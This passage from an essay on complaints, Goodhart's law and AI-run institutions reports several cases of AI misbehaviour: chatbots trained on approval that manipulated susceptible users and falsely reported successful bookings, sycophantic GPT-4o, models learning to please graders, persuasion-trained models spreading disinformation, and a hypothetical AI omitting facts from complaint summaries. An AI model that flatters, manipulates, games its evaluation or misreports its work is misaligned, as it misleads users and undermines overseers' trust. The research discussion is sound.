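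In the town, complaints are scattered among more institutions than any of these channels covered. Patients write to the clinic, tenants to the council and workers to the warehouse. A health service ombudsman would see thousands of complaints about waits and perhaps none about rents, so he could pool all his cases and still miss the housing shortage. He would also have to question people who have no complaint. Fujitsu's engineers knew about Horizon's faults though they had never run a branch, and a doctor who turned down a job at the clinic may know more about the cause of the waits than any of the patients.

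## Satisfaction scores and complaint rates as targets

Investigating complaints takes time, so managers often watch a single number instead, such as the share of patients who say they are satisfied or the number who complain. When nobody knows why care has declined, the town's health authority could pay a bonus to clinics whose scores improve and leave the staff to work out what to fix, much as Ferejohn's voters re-elect an official for good results. This works only if the score still reflects the quality of care once people's pay depends on it, and Goodhart's law suggests that it often won't.

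### How a score comes apart from what it measures

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified. In *regressional* Goodhart, people who select for high scores also select for noise. Suppose clinics' true quality averages 70 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and luck in who answers the survey adds noise with a standard deviation of 4. Luck then accounts for 64% of the variance in scores, so a clinic that scores 80 probably has a true quality of about 73.6. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician can allow for luck.

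In *extremal* Goodhart, a link between scores and quality that holds for ordinary scores fails at extreme ones. Doctors who listen carefully tend to get good scores, but a doctor who wants ten out of ten from every patient may have to prescribe whatever patients ask for. This failure is harder to anticipate because nobody has yet seen what happens at scores that high.

In *causal* Goodhart, the score and the goal rise together, but raising the score does not advance the goal. Well-staffed clinics have both short waits and cheerful receptionists, but training receptionists to be cheerful will not shorten the waits. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone deliberately manipulates the score. A clinic might give the questionnaire only to patients who look pleased, and an office in Beijing can plead with callers to change their answers. A complaint count can fail in all these ways, since it also falls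 when fewer people notice the harm, blame the clinic or bother to complain.

### When chasing a score does harm

A flawed score can still be better than none. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model to find out when it is not:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

A clinic's satisfaction score measures its quality with some error. If the errors follow a bell curve, clinics with higher scores are still better on average, though the difference in quality is smaller than the difference in scores. Problems start when huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality. As huge errors become more common, pushing for higher scores goes from useful to useless and then to harmful, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025).

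Suppose a health service has 1,000 clinics whose quality varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their scores match their quality, except that ten average clinics use a trick that adds 40 points to their scores, which puts them in the top ten. The 100 clinics with the highest scores are still, on average, about 8 points better than the typical clinic, because the other 90 scored well without the trick. The health service would therefore do better to learn from the top 100 than from the top ten.

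A target can also change how people divide their effort. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two things of value. Let *x* be how pleasant a visit to the clinic is and *y* how well the clinic treats people. The satisfaction survey measures only *x*, but both matter equally, so the total value is *x* + *y*. The clinic can achieve only combinations for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, so each further unit of either takes twice as many resources as the last.

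| Pleasantness (in the score) | Treatment (not in the score) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

A clinic that starts with 3 units each of satisfaction and treatment has some money to spare, so at first its satisfaction score and its total value rise together. After that, the staff can raise the score only by taking resources from treatment. When the score reaches 4, the total has fallen back to 6, and at the highest possible score nothing is left for treatment. The best result would have been 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. The same target can help a worse clinic, since one that started with 2 of each would still raise its total slightly, from 4 to 4.25, by reaching the highest score.

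Neth concludes that maximising a score will eventually leave people worse off than they are now if the score omits something important enough. The omitted thing must now be above its minimum, and reducing it to that minimum must make things worse than they are today, whatever else improves. Most public services plausibly meet these conditions. However, the result is about the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. Most managers also lack the means to push a score to its limit.

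The limited power of managers who pursue these scores may protect the public. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a score, unless the score conveys an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A weaker agent can still make things better than they are now with much less information. A crude satisfaction score might therefore do some good when a clinic manager pursues it but great harm when a powerful AI system does.

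### Recorded crime in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales decide what to record as a crime and are then judged by the total. The UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014) reports that a committee of MPs found that numerical targets gave officers an incentive to misrecord crime. Inspectors estimated that year that forces were recording only 80.5% of the crimes they should have, and 66.9% of violent crimes. The statistics regulator removed the figures' accreditation as National Statistics, although they are still official statistics. Targets may not have caused all of this, since the committee also blamed lax compliance with the recording rules.

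The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, has since checked samples of reports from each force and graded the results. Its *How effectively do the police record crime?* puts the share of reported crimes that were recorded at 94.8% in 2023–25. Forces adapted to this score too. *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024), from the statistics regulator, OSR, reports that some thought it better to record a doubtful crime than to fail an inspection. Inspectors found that about 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been in the figures. But the share of reported crimes missing from the figures fell by 14 percentage points, so the inspections seem to have removed far more errors than they added.

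Better recording then made crime appear to rise. *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), from the national statistics office (ONS), gives 3.6 million recorded crimes for the year to March 2015 and 5.2 million for the year to March 2026, excluding fraud and computer misuse. Over the same decade, a large survey of people's own experiences of crime found that crime had generally decreased, with exceptions such as fraud. ONS attributes the rise in the police figures largely to better recording. But an improvement in recording from 80.5% to 94.8% would raise the figures by only about 18%, and they rose by 44%. Changes in the counting rules and in police activity probably explain some of the rest. In 2024 OSR said it was still unclear why the police figures and the survey differed.

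A resident who looks up recorded crime to check whether her unease is justified could therefore be badly misled. According to OSR, most survey respondents believe that crime has risen, even when their combined answers show long-term falls in many kinds of crime. Christiano and Clarke worried that good figures could hide a real decline. Here, recorded crime rose, and the public's sense of decline may be mistaken.

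### Satisfied patients and five-star workers

Patients can usually tell whether a doctor was kind, but much medical care is a credence good, so they often cannot tell whether the treatment was right. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) compared American adults' ratings of their doctors with the patients' later medical spending and deaths. The most satisfied quarter cost 8.8% more to treat in the following year than the least satisfied quarter. The most satisfied patients also had a 26% higher risk of dying over an average of 3.9 years, after adjusting for age, income, illness and other factors. Only 1,396 of the 36,428 patients died, so the true difference could plausibly be between 5% and 53%. Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may receive more of the tests and drugs they ask for, some of which harm them.

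The difference grew to 44% when Fenton and colleagues left out the sickest patients, who might rate their doctors more highly because they depend on them more. But *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, which used the same survey, found a significant link for deaths that medical care could not have prevented and none for deaths that it could have. This pattern would be odd if popular doctors were giving worse care. More than half the patients also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ratings within a year, so one year's rating is a poor measure of a patient's satisfaction over a follow-up of up to six years.

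Most other research is more favorable to patients' ratings. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (2014) and concluded that better patient experiences are associated with better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. According to RAND's *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (2014), dozens of studies found either a positive link between patient experience and clinical quality or no link.

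However, these studies mostly test whether satisfaction goes with good care, not what happens when pay depends on satisfaction. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patients' ratings were more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain, although such scans bring little or no benefit. A health authority could therefore learn a lot from a satisfaction survey but make it less useful by tying bonuses to the results.

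Scores can also lose their value when nobody is trying to cheat. *Reputation Inflation*, by Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden, examines an online marketplace for freelance work. The share of workers who received a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years, and better work could explain only part of the increase. Employers did not want to harm a worker by giving less than the usual mark. As more of them gave five stars, four stars became more damaging, so fewer employers were willing to give four. Employers were franker in private feedback, but the private scores also rose once the platform began to publish their averages.

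### AI systems trained on approval

Developers train many AI systems on ratings from evaluators or users, which makes the kinds of answers those people prefer more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a simple way this can go wrong. If informative answers also tend to be long, a system may learn to write longer answers that are no more informative. The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their evaluators, but the paper warns that later ones might.

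Two experiments in 2024 found that training AI models on approval can teach them to win it without serving users better. Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. One chatbot learned to tell users it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested real people, who had a few minutes to judge each answer. Training on human approval made the models more convincing but no more accurate. People became 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer about a long text and 18 points more likely to accept a faulty computer program.

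The problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the test scores were good and users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. It began to withdraw the update within days, after users complained. Like the town's residents, the testers had sensed a problem that they could not trace and that did not appear in the figures.

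Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues showed why users' ratings offer so little protection against flattery. In one experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI system. Those who talked to a flattering system became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the systems by ratings, or even by sales, would choose the one that left its customers worse off.

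Elections also reward approval. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models that wrote campaign messages increased their share of the vote by 4.9%, but disinformation in the messages rose by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Real voters may be harder to sway than simulated ones, but the experiment suggests that a system can produce something like populist misdirection just by repeating whatever wins votes.

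The problem persists in newer models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that large models trained on imperfect scores rarely fail outright, but learn to look good under evaluation without doing what their developers wanted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how this tendency develops. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. Models that the public uses do get safety training, so they may behave better. Still, the finding suggests that a system can learn to please its grader in general, in which case fixing one faulty score would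 not be enough.

### Ways to protect a score

Random audits have worked fairly well for the police, but they are expensive. To estimate a recording rate of about 95% to within one percentage point, inspectors must check roughly 1,800 reports per force, or nearly 80,000 across all 43 forces. They inspect each force only every three to five years, according to OSR, and nobody knows how accurately it records crime in between. Police can also evade an audit by talking a victim out of making a report, which leaves inspectors nothing to sample. Random audits can easily miss rare harms too. If a chatbot manipulates only the 2% of users who are susceptible, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no manipulation.

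Outsiders can instead measure the result itself. The crime survey covers about 31,000 people, and the police have no say in who takes part. But that is only about 720 people per force, too few to detect a small local change. The survey also leaves out homicide and crimes against businesses, according to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026). ONS's *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026) reports that the response rate fell from 64% just before the pandemic to 48% in the year to March 2026.

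Targets based on an independent survey can still reward appearances if the survey asks about them. In January 2026 the UK government's *Police Performance Framework* set new national targets and ambitions, including an increase in the share of adults who see officers on foot patrol about once a week. A chief constable can raise that share by sending patrols down busy shopping streets, whether or not crime is a problem there.

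Delaying the rating gives people time to find out whether they got what they needed. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) tried this with an AI shopping assistant, asking evaluators to rate its advice only after seeing a simulation of what would happen to a customer who took it. Customers were more satisfied with an assistant trained on these ratings than with one trained on immediate ratings, and were more likely to get what they wanted. This method depends on an accurate simulation, and a system might learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes. Waiting for real outcomes avoids that problem but takes longer, and by then other things will have affected a patient's health and the manager responsible may have left.

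Judging an organisation on several measures makes it harder for it to gain by neglecting what any one of them omits. Arrests in Manchester rose by 52% after the chief constable made them a priority, but charges rose by only 30%, according to JUSTICE's *Policing White Paper*. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, thinks officers felt pressure to meet quotas. That may be right, but if officers were already arresting the most obvious suspects, extra arrests would probably produce weaker cases even without quotas. Either way, someone who looked only at arrests would have overestimated the improvement.

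The new police framework therefore combines headline measures, such as answering 90% of emergency calls within ten seconds, with others that officials monitor for side effects. Collecting them takes staff time, and forces will supply some of the figures themselves, including how quickly they reach urgent incidents. Neth also points out that even a set of measures can miss something that nobody knows how to measure.

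Managers can also collect scores without rewarding anyone for them. The MPs who investigated crime figures in 2014 wanted all police forces to drop targets, as some elected police commissioners already had. The Police Foundation's *How should we use police targets?* replied that a few targets can improve performance if managers use them carefully. The history of crime recording supports this, since police forces told OSR that the inspections had been instrumental in their improvement. The UK government now plans to publish comparisons between forces and intervene in those that fail, so the scores will matter more.

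It is also hard to collect a score without letting it influence decisions. A developer could leave users' ratings out of training but still release whichever version users rate highest. Doing this for every update would select for flattery, though more slowly than training on the ratings would.

Neth also considers a more modest rule, which is to pursue a score until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. People need to know only that something has gone wrong, not what it is, so the town residents' vague dissatisfaction could be enough. OpenAI's withdrawal of its update followed roughly this pattern. One drawback is that the rule would also end a reform that makes things worse before it makes them better. The rule can also fail if the score measures how people feel. Clinic staff who earn bonuses for satisfied patients have a reason to soothe the people who would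 otherwise report a problem. The authority would then do better to ask people the staff never had a chance to please, such as those who gave up trying to get an appointment.

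## Would AI-run institutions hear complaints or manage them?

Patients who give up trying to get an appointment may now be dealing with an AI system instead of a busy phone line. In an *AI-run institution*, AI systems make most of the operating decisions, including how to handle complaints. Hardly any large institutions work this way yet, but many companies and some public agencies already use AI agents to answer, sort and close complaints. Their results give some idea of whether an AI-run institution would fix the problems people complain about or mainly get better at calming them down.

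### What companies and agencies count

Talkdesk, which sells customer service software, reported in August 2026 that 98% of organisations used AI somewhere in their dealings with customers. Only 15% had connected AI agents across departments so that they could resolve a customer's problem from start to finish, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience* (2026). Talkdesk sells software that makes these connections, so it benefits if the gap looks large. But the finding fits the common experience of a chatbot that can explain the refund policy but cannot issue a refund.

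Managers often judge these systems by speed. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that L'Oréal's AI tools cut the time its advisers spend on a case by 64%. An adviser who once clicked through about 15 screens to issue a discount code now types a request. This helps a customer waiting for the code, but a case can also end quickly because the company refused the customer's request.

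Another common measure is the *containment rate*, the share of contacts that never reach a person. Suppose 10,000 people contact a company's AI agent in a month. The agent solves the problem for 5,000 of them, 2,000 give up and 3,000 reach a member of staff, so the containment rate is 70%. If the company then hides the option to speak to staff, and half of those 3,000 also give up, the rate rises to 85% although the agent has solved nothing more. *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution* (Knight, 2026) reports that, according to industry analysts, companies increasingly look at whether AI resolves the problem. That would be a better measure, as long as someone other than the company decides what counts as resolved.

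The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Repeat enquiries are harder to manipulate than containment, the share of enquiries that never reach a human, because customers with unsolved problems often come back. Yet in 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality, and the company began recruiting people again. That August, Commonwealth Bank of Australia dropped a plan to cut 45 jobs. The bank had said that a voice bot was reducing calls by 2,000 a week, but the staff union said calls were rising and managers had to answer phones. In both cases, someone could still see that the figures were incomplete.

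Public agencies have similar problems with their figures. The US Social Security Administration put an AI agent on its national phone line in 2025 and reported much shorter waits, but its average left out the time callers spent waiting for a callback.

Some laws give people the right to have a human involved in their case. The European Union's data protection rules let people ask for human intervention when a company or agency uses automation alone to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's Digital Services Act bars larger online platforms from relying on automation alone to decide complaints about removed posts. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that lets customers of large companies ask to speak to a person. These rights help most when the employee who responds can change the decision, rather than only repeat what the AI system has already said.

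### Whom people blame when software decides

Automation may also reduce complaints by making people less angry. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues told people about companies whose hiring discriminated against women. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, and less likely to hold the company legally liable. They seemed to think that an algorithm could not have a prejudiced motive. This fits Felstiner and colleagues' point that people voice grievances more readily against someone who seems to have acted on purpose.

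Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi found in 2021 that consumers also reacted less negatively to a brand's harmful mistake when an algorithm had made it, but were less forgiving if the algorithm seemed human. Companies that give their AI agents names and friendly voices may therefore lose some of this protection. Adam Ozer and colleagues (2024) found no general shift in blame when judges followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. This may be because a judge still made the decision, while in Bigman's scenarios the algorithm did. If so, the findings of less outrage are the better guide to AI-run institutions, where there may be no human decision-maker to blame.

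Chiara Longoni and colleagues (2023) found that people generalised more readily from an AI system's failure in one government to AI in other governments than they did from a human official's mistake. An institution might therefore escape blame for its own AI system while the public grew angrier at AI in general.

Courts can be less lenient than the public. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the passenger knew what the chatbot had told him and could show that it was wrong, whereas the town's warehouse workers do not know what the planning program told their manager.

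Delegating to AI may change managers as well as customers. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than a fifth were honest when they could instead set an AI system a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. A manager who tells an AI system to reduce open complaints, without saying how, is in much the same position and may never learn which methods it used.

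### Complaints written with AI

People who complain can use AI too. More than half of consumers now use it to help with customer service queries, according to Sandle (2026) in *Q&A*. The best evidence on complaints comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that forwards complaints to financial companies and publishes many of them.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 687,241 of these complaints in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They estimated that AI had written or substantially changed about 18% of the text by August 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees (19.9% against 17.4%), but lower outside the most urban areas. Liang and colleagues did not establish whether AI helped these people get what they wanted.

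Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, found that using AI to write a complaint probably improved its chance of success. After ChatGPT's release, companies granted some form of relief, such as money or a corrected record, for 49.3% of complaints that AI had probably written and 39.9% of those a person had probably written. People who use AI may differ in other ways, so the researchers used two neighbourhood features that should influence AI use but not otherwise affect a company's decision: internet access and the share of residents who spoke another language at home. Before ChatGPT, neither was detectably related to relief. Using this method, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, and that the people who used it were otherwise less likely than average to succeed.

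In three experiments, people rated themselves slightly more likely to pay compensation when ChatGPT had edited a complaint without changing the facts. In one experiment, the edited complaints were no longer than the originals, and the advantage was smaller but still present. The experiments support the idea that clearer writing helps, though the participants were not spending a company's money.

The advantage may not last. If complaint handlers take polished writing as a sign of a serious customer, they will have little reason to do so once everyone's writing is polished. The data end in March 2024, so they do not show how companies have adapted since. CustomerSure, which sells customer feedback software, says that three of its clients in housing and insurance have noticed complaints drafted with AI, and that one is upholding a smaller share of complaints. This is weak evidence, and the share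 could have fallen either because handlers have become sceptical or because more people with poor cases now complain.

AI complaint handlers might be less influenced by polished writing than human ones. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI models rewrite financial complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social class. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. Changes in relevant facts affected their responses 49 to 387 times more strongly than changes in style. Complaints in styles that suggested an older, better educated or richer writer got slightly better outcomes, but no gap in payment rates exceeded half a percentage point.

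However, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style nearly removed one system's bias by education and class, but did not make its individual decisions more consistent. Priest also told the systems that companies had paid in only 2.6% of past cases. A company that gave its AI system similar information could end up with one that treats customers roughly equally but continues the company's habit of refusing to pay them.

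### When complaints become cheap

If writing a complaint takes a minute, institutions may receive more than they can read. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 352,000 complaints in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Nobody knows how much of this growth is due to AI. The agency blames much of the growth on credit repair companies and others who misuse the system.

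WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that monetary relief rose 12% between 2024 and 2025, from $93.5 million to about $105 million. Complaints grew faster, so the average fell from about $29 a complaint to about $16. That drop exaggerates how much harder it became to get money back, because 88% of the complaints in 2025 were about credit reports, where success usually means a correction. Companies answered 99.6% of all complaints on time, but 53% of the answers gave an explanation without relief, and less than 1% included money.

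Companies may also have stopped fearing the CFPB. Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, found that the share of complaints that brought relief fell from around half to less than 5% by November 2025. It attributes the fall to companies' belief that no one would hold them accountable. The CFPB's figures, from the following March, show relief in more than a third of the year's complaints. Delay may explain some of the difference, because companies can take up to 60 days to give a final answer and the group was writing in December.

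The agency has responded by making complaints harder to file. It now tells people with an error in their credit report to dispute it with the credit bureau first, and it plans stricter identity checks. Some caution is reasonable if fraudsters are flooding the system, but companies, not independent investigators, reported most of the suspected fraud. One credit bureau returned over 90% of the roughly 470,000 complaints that companies sent back as suspected fraud. NCLC (2026), a consumer law organisation, reports that people now see warnings before filing any complaint, including one about a mortgage, and that the changes appear to follow industry requests.

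AI can therefore raise or lower the number of complaints. In the earlier example, 40% of the people who noticed the long waits blamed the health authority, and a quarter of those complained, producing 5,000 complaints. If automation lowers the share who blame the authority to 30% but AI assistants double the complaint rate among them, there will be 7,500 complaints. If the authority then adds enough warnings and identity checks to bring that rate back to a quarter, there will be 3,750, fewer than before anyone used AI.

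### Searching thousands of complaints for a cause

A large number of complaints is also evidence, but officials have rarely had time to read it. American state insurance departments received 259,345 official complaints in 2021 and completed 1,474 examinations of how companies treated customers, or one for every 176 complaints, according to *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (2023).

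Suppose the town's health authority and its neighbours have 20,000 complaints about waits, 40 of which mention a doctor who turned down a job because she could not find a house. An official who reads 200 complaints at random has a 67% chance of seeing none of the 40. An AI system can read all 20,000 and list every explanation patients offer. Someone would still have to test these explanations against other records, because the patients may all be wrong about the cause.

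A company that wants to manage complaints can use the same methods. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) uses machine learning to sort CFPB complaints by topic and predict which ones will get the customer money. A regulator could use such predictions to find customers whom a company has treated unusually badly, but the company could also use them to pay off the customers who are likely to win and send everyone else an explanation. The paper also notes earlier warnings that automatic sorting can produce different topics when researchers repeat it.

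What anyone learns therefore depends on who holds the records. Companies and agencies hold their own chat logs, call recordings and internal decisions. Outsiders can study American financial complaints because the CFPB publishes them, but it releases a customer's description of what happened only with the customer's consent, and researchers cannot see which employee or team handled the complaint. Publishing even this much has an effect. Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025) found that CFPB-supervised banks lost uninsured deposits after customers complained about them, and responded with higher interest rates. These depositors put pressure on the banks without knowing why service was bad, but higher rates do not necessarily improve the service.

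AI developers hold another set of records, because people describe their problems to chatbots. The town's residents might ask the same AI assistant about their clinic, their rent and their lost shifts, so its developer could see a pattern that no single ombudsman would. In 2024, Anthropic described a tool that groups users' conversations by topic while protecting their privacy. A developer could publish such patterns, but it has no duty to look for them. It may also be reluctant to publicise problems at an institution that buys its software.

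### Banning AI in schools

Politicians can act quickly when the use of AI is easy to see. Education Week reported that the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. People worried about children's learning could point to a particular technology, and school officials had the power to keep it out of class.

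Officials acted without proof of harm. A Stanford review that Education Week covered in November found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. A complete ban stops both uses, so it could prevent some harm but also remove a useful tutor.

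The bans are evidence against the idea that the public will accept AI passively. But banning a chatbot from a classroom is much easier than banning whatever is lengthening a clinic's waits. The warehouse's planning program is probably closer to the clinic case, because residents never see it and may not know it exists.

### What indefinite absorption would require

The scenarios of Christiano and of Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that institutions absorb dissatisfaction indefinitely, so that people keep feeling a decline without ever correcting it. The institutions would have to control most feedback channels at once, because a patient calmed by a chatbot can still vote, sue or march. It would also have to be true that no rival company, lawyer, journalist or opposition party could gain by exposing the harm, that nobody could measure it independently, and that the AI advisers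 people consult favored some other interest over the complainant's.

These conditions are hard to meet, especially together. Suppose rivals, courts, reporters and independent surveys each have a 5% chance a year of exposing a hidden harm. If they work independently, the harm has less than a 2% chance of staying hidden for 20 years. If all four rely on the same AI system for their information, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance rises to 36%. Even then, permanent concealment would require the yearly chance of exposure to fall almost to zero.

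No country with competitive elections and independent courts now meets all these conditions. People can choose among AI systems from competing developers, and some researchers build advisers specifically for complainants. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), for example, describes a chatbot that helps Indian consumers prepare complaints. But these safeguards can weaken separately, without any institution planning it. A public agency can stop publishing a figure without controlling the courts, and a town with one clinic already has no rival clinic to expose its failures. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that people can lose control when distorted or late information misleads them, even if no AI system gains control.

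Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone could lose power so gradually. He argues that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, leaders will have truthful AI advisers that can warn them of a catastrophe. A slow decline would also give people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

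That last possibility offers little comfort to the town's residents. If a few people owned the AI systems and no longer needed anyone else's work, they would have the means and a reason to calm everyone else's complaints. Davidson's argument would then show that people were still in charge, but not that residents could influence those in charge.

Davidson also tried to make the case against his own view. People might prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, and developers might stop offering truthful answers on subjects that make them look bad. The few who still used truthful systems would warn others, who would take the warnings as attacks. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. The finding that people prefer flattering chatbots makes it somewhat more plausible. But if an AI adviser misleads a patient about her refund or her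 place in the queue, she will eventually be able to check one of its answers.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that a government's AI systems would probably serve the institution, not the people nominally in charge of it. He noted that British tax officials still act in the king's name, but the king has little say in what they collect or how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings had not lost their power quietly, since Parliament's supporters executed one and overthrew another. The objection is historically accurate, but Kulveit's point could apply on a smaller scale without a revolution. For example, a health authority's director might want to know why waiting times are growing, but have told her AI system to protect the authority's reputation. The system might then leave the funding formula out of its summary of complaints.

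Defenders of the gradual scenarios also doubt that rights to challenge decisions would be enough, because people may lose the expertise to use them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a simulation in which people's capacity to govern passes the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Adding both ways to contest decisions and rules that direct attention to serious problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it. These dates depend on the model's assumed equations and starting values, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is more plausible than the dates, since an official who has accepted an AI system's summaries for ten years may no longer know how to investigate a complaint herself.

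The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes a decline worse but omitting feedback that could stop it. He expects people to interpret what AI is doing to them, organise and fight back, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812. Skilled professionals who lose work to AI may be better placed to organise than the Luddites. He adds that whom the public holds responsible for a layoff matters more politically than whether AI caused it.

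That makes resistance more likely, but people may still resist the wrong thing. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that unrest can strengthen those in power if they suppress it. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, apparently without warning. By then people might have gone decades without a reliable account of what had changed, and the records they needed to find the cause could be summaries written by the systems they were rebelling against.
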